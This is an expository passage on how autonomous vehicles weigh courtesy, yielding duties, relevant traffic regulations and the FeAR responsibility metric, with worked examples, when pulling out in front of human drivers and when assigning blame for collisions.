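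The courtesy term also leaves out the risk that the person fails to respond, which is part of the objection. The robot calculates the term by assuming that the person responds in the best way for themselves. If braking in time delays the person by three seconds, the term counts those seconds but not the chance that they fail to brake. To cover that risk, a designer would have to add the probability of a failure multiplied by the harm it would cause.

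Courtesy to one person can also inconvenience others. In another simulation, the robot had to enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction. With a high enough λ, it first backed up to block a car behind it from getting in the oncoming driver's way. Sun and colleagues note that this may not be practical on a real road, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an unsolved problem.

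### A separate duty to yield

Nistér and colleagues, who developed the Safety Force Field, handle yielding in a separate layer of software above collision avoidance. They define yielding as driving so that the other person comes under no safety constraint, and leaving enough margin for them to see this. A robot that has to yield may still cross first if it has plenty of room. Otherwise it must stay far enough back that the other driver doesn't worry about it pulling out.

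Nistér and colleagues separate the layers because a car can avoid every collision and still fail to yield, for example by driving into an intersection and stopping there. The robot must also brake when another driver wrongly takes its turn. Deciding who has priority requires reading signs and traffic lights and knowing local rules, and they don't want an error in any of this to disable emergency braking.

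The same arrangement would suit the backup-action constraint. The yielding layer would keep the robot on the side road until it could cross without making anyone brake, and the shield would still protect people if that layer made a mistake. This answers the objection better than a courtesy weight because the robot can't trade a person's priority for its own time. However, if the yielding layer wrongly assigns priority to the robot, the shield will let the robot set off when the person is 76 metres away.

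A duty to yield is also hard to define precisely. Nistér and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left onto a main road with plenty of room and then comes up behind a stopped vehicle. Drivers behind the car will eventually have to brake. At some point the car no longer has to yield to them and they become responsible for not hitting it, but no formula determines when.

The law is less strict than their definition may suggest. Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (Overheid.nl, 2016), a driver who must give way may not proceed if this might force others to change speed or direction abruptly. Braking at 1 m/s² is hardly abrupt, so a robot could comply with the Convention and still rely on people to slow down a little. Relying on them to slow from 20 to 8 metres per second in four seconds is much harder to defend.

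### How people rely on one another

Human drivers also expect others to make room. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that people often change lanes in ways that would break the distance rule in Regulation No. 157. Inala and colleagues point out in the earlier draft that drivers sometimes stop in the road to let passengers in or out, and that others are expected to slow down for them.

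A robot that never relied on people giving way might wait a very long time. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates a robot merging onto a main road from a ramp. In one run, the robot sped up to merge, and half a second later the driver behind accelerated to keep it out. The robot revised its estimate of that driver and merged in front of a more cautious one further back. When all the drivers were aggressive, it had to keep slowing down before it could merge.

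This reply shows that some reliance is unavoidable, but not that any amount is acceptable. People also limit how much they ask of each other. Sun and colleagues fitted their model to 100 recorded lane changes on a Californian highway and tested it on another 53. With the courtesy term, the model predicted paths that were closer to the real drivers' and left more room for the person behind. The drivers apparently gave some weight to other people's convenience.

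The merging simulation also raises a question of fairness. If robots learn to pull out in front of whoever is most likely to brake, considerate drivers will do most of the braking. A human driver who pushes in may let somebody else in later, but a robot will do so only if its designer programs it to. Small demands on other drivers also add up across a fleet of robots.

Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) said that automated cars should behave in ways that other road users see as fair and courteous. One warned against actions that look threatening. A robot that pulls out in front of someone at the last permissible moment might well look threatening, even if its designer has proved that the person can stop.

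UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance (as published in EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database) requires systems to aim not to disrupt the flow of traffic. It also forbids them to knowingly propose a maneuver that would make others "unreasonably decelerate or evade". Because the ban covers only unreasonable reactions, it still allows maneuvers that require ordinary adjustments from other road users.

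### Counting the options a robot removes

*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, by George and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, offers a way to measure how much one road user restricts another. It starts from the set of accelerations open to the person, and keeps those that would not lead to a collision within a chosen time. Let V be the size of the remaining set. The robot's feasible action-space reduction (FeAR) is then

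FeAR = (V if the robot makes the expected move − V given its actual move) / (V if the robot makes the expected move).

The result is limited to values between −1 and 1. A positive value means the robot has removed some of the person's options, which George and colleagues call *assertive*. A negative value means it has added options, which they call *courteous*. In their example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and scores 0.3 towards the pedestrian, who slows down to make room and scores −0.1 towards the robot.

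For the robot on the side road, a simplified version can ignore steering and the response delay. Suppose the person can choose any steady acceleration from −8 to +2 m/s², a range of 10, and the robot is expected to wait. If it waits, every option is safe. If it sets off when the person is 76 metres away, they must not cover more than 76 metres in five seconds:

20 × 5 + ½ × a × 5² ≤ 76, so a ≤ −1.9 m/s².

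The safe range shrinks from 10 to 6.1, and FeAR is 0.39. If the robot waits until the person is 92 metres away, FeAR falls to 0.26.

The backup-action constraint requires only that every action in B would be enough, however few options the person has left, so the result depends on what the designer puts in B. If the designer assumed that everyone brakes at 7 m/s² or harder, the robot could remove nine-tenths of the person's options and still satisfy the constraint.

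FeAR would not be a good replacement for the constraint, though, because it treats all options as equally important. Suppose the robot follows a person so closely that it would hit them if they braked at more than 6 m/s². The robot has removed only the accelerations from −8 to −6 m/s², so FeAR is 0.2, about half the value for pulling out at 76 metres. But the constraint permits pulling out and forbids following this closely, because the person may need to brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency. A designer could use the constraint to exclude dangerous actions and FeAR to choose among the rest.

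FeAR also accounts for restrictions that others have imposed. If a lorry is so close behind the person that braking at more than 5 m/s² would cause a collision, the person starts with a range of only 7 m/s². The robot on the side road still removes 3.9 m/s², which is now 56% of that range. This fits the intuition that pulling out in front of somebody is worse when their options are already limited.

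The score depends heavily on the expected move. If the robot had priority and was expected to cross, its FeAR would be zero however hard the person had to brake. As with courteous planning, somebody must decide beforehand who should go first. Caution can also raise the score. In one of George and colleagues' examples, where two road users are on crossing paths, one scores 0.1 for slowing down, because this blocks the other's way for longer, and −0.2 for speeding up and getting out of the way.

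The measure has other limitations. If two cars close in on a person from both sides and either alone would have caused a collision, both score zero, because the person could not have avoided a collision even if one of them had behaved as expected. The calculation also ignores what happened before the chosen moment, and it is too slow to run while a robot is driving.

### Who is to blame for a collision

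In the earlier draft, Inala and colleagues wrote that if the robot acts safely under their assumptions, "the human would be at fault for any resulting accident". In the later version, they withdrew this claim and made the designer responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers meet.

The change matters because the theorem holds for any B that leaves the cars a way to stop. Under the earlier wording, a designer could assume that everyone brakes at 7 m/s², get a faster robot, and blame any driver who braked less hard. The later wording makes the designer responsible for the consequences of an unrealistic assumption.

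After a collision, the proof can show at most that the person failed to meet one of its assumptions, not that they did anything wrong. Their brakes may have been weaker than the designer assumed, or they may not have expected the robot to stop. No one can tell from records of how the cars moved whether the person expected the stop, or prove mathematically that they should have.

Another approach is to ask whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* applies three reference-driver models to crashes in deliberately dangerous simulated city traffic. The automated car was responsible for 88.7% of the crashes under the fuzzy-logic driver model from Regulation No. 157, 79.7% under the Japanese model, and 97.1% under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It was responsible under all three models in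 73.8% of the crashes, and none of the three reference drivers could have avoided 2.2%. In the remaining 24%, the verdict depended on which reference driver was used.

Applying this test to the person instead of the robot would bring back the problem with the earlier draft. A reference driver who responds in one second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops from 20 metres per second in 45 metres. If a robot pulled out 46 metres ahead of drivers travelling at that speed, any driver who hit it would be at fault under the test, even though the robot had chosen the distance. The result of a fair test would also depend on whether a careful robot would have pulled out there.

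Both sides can contribute to the same crash. George and colleagues describe one in which a road user speeds up towards another who is slowing down in front. They give the follower a causal responsibility score of 0.5 towards the leader, and the leader a score of 0.2 towards the follower. They stress that causal responsibility, which is all these scores measure, is necessary for blame but not sufficient. Blame also depends on what those involved knew and intended. For a collision with a shielded robot, that includes whether the person could anticipate the collision and what the designer knew about how hard people brake.
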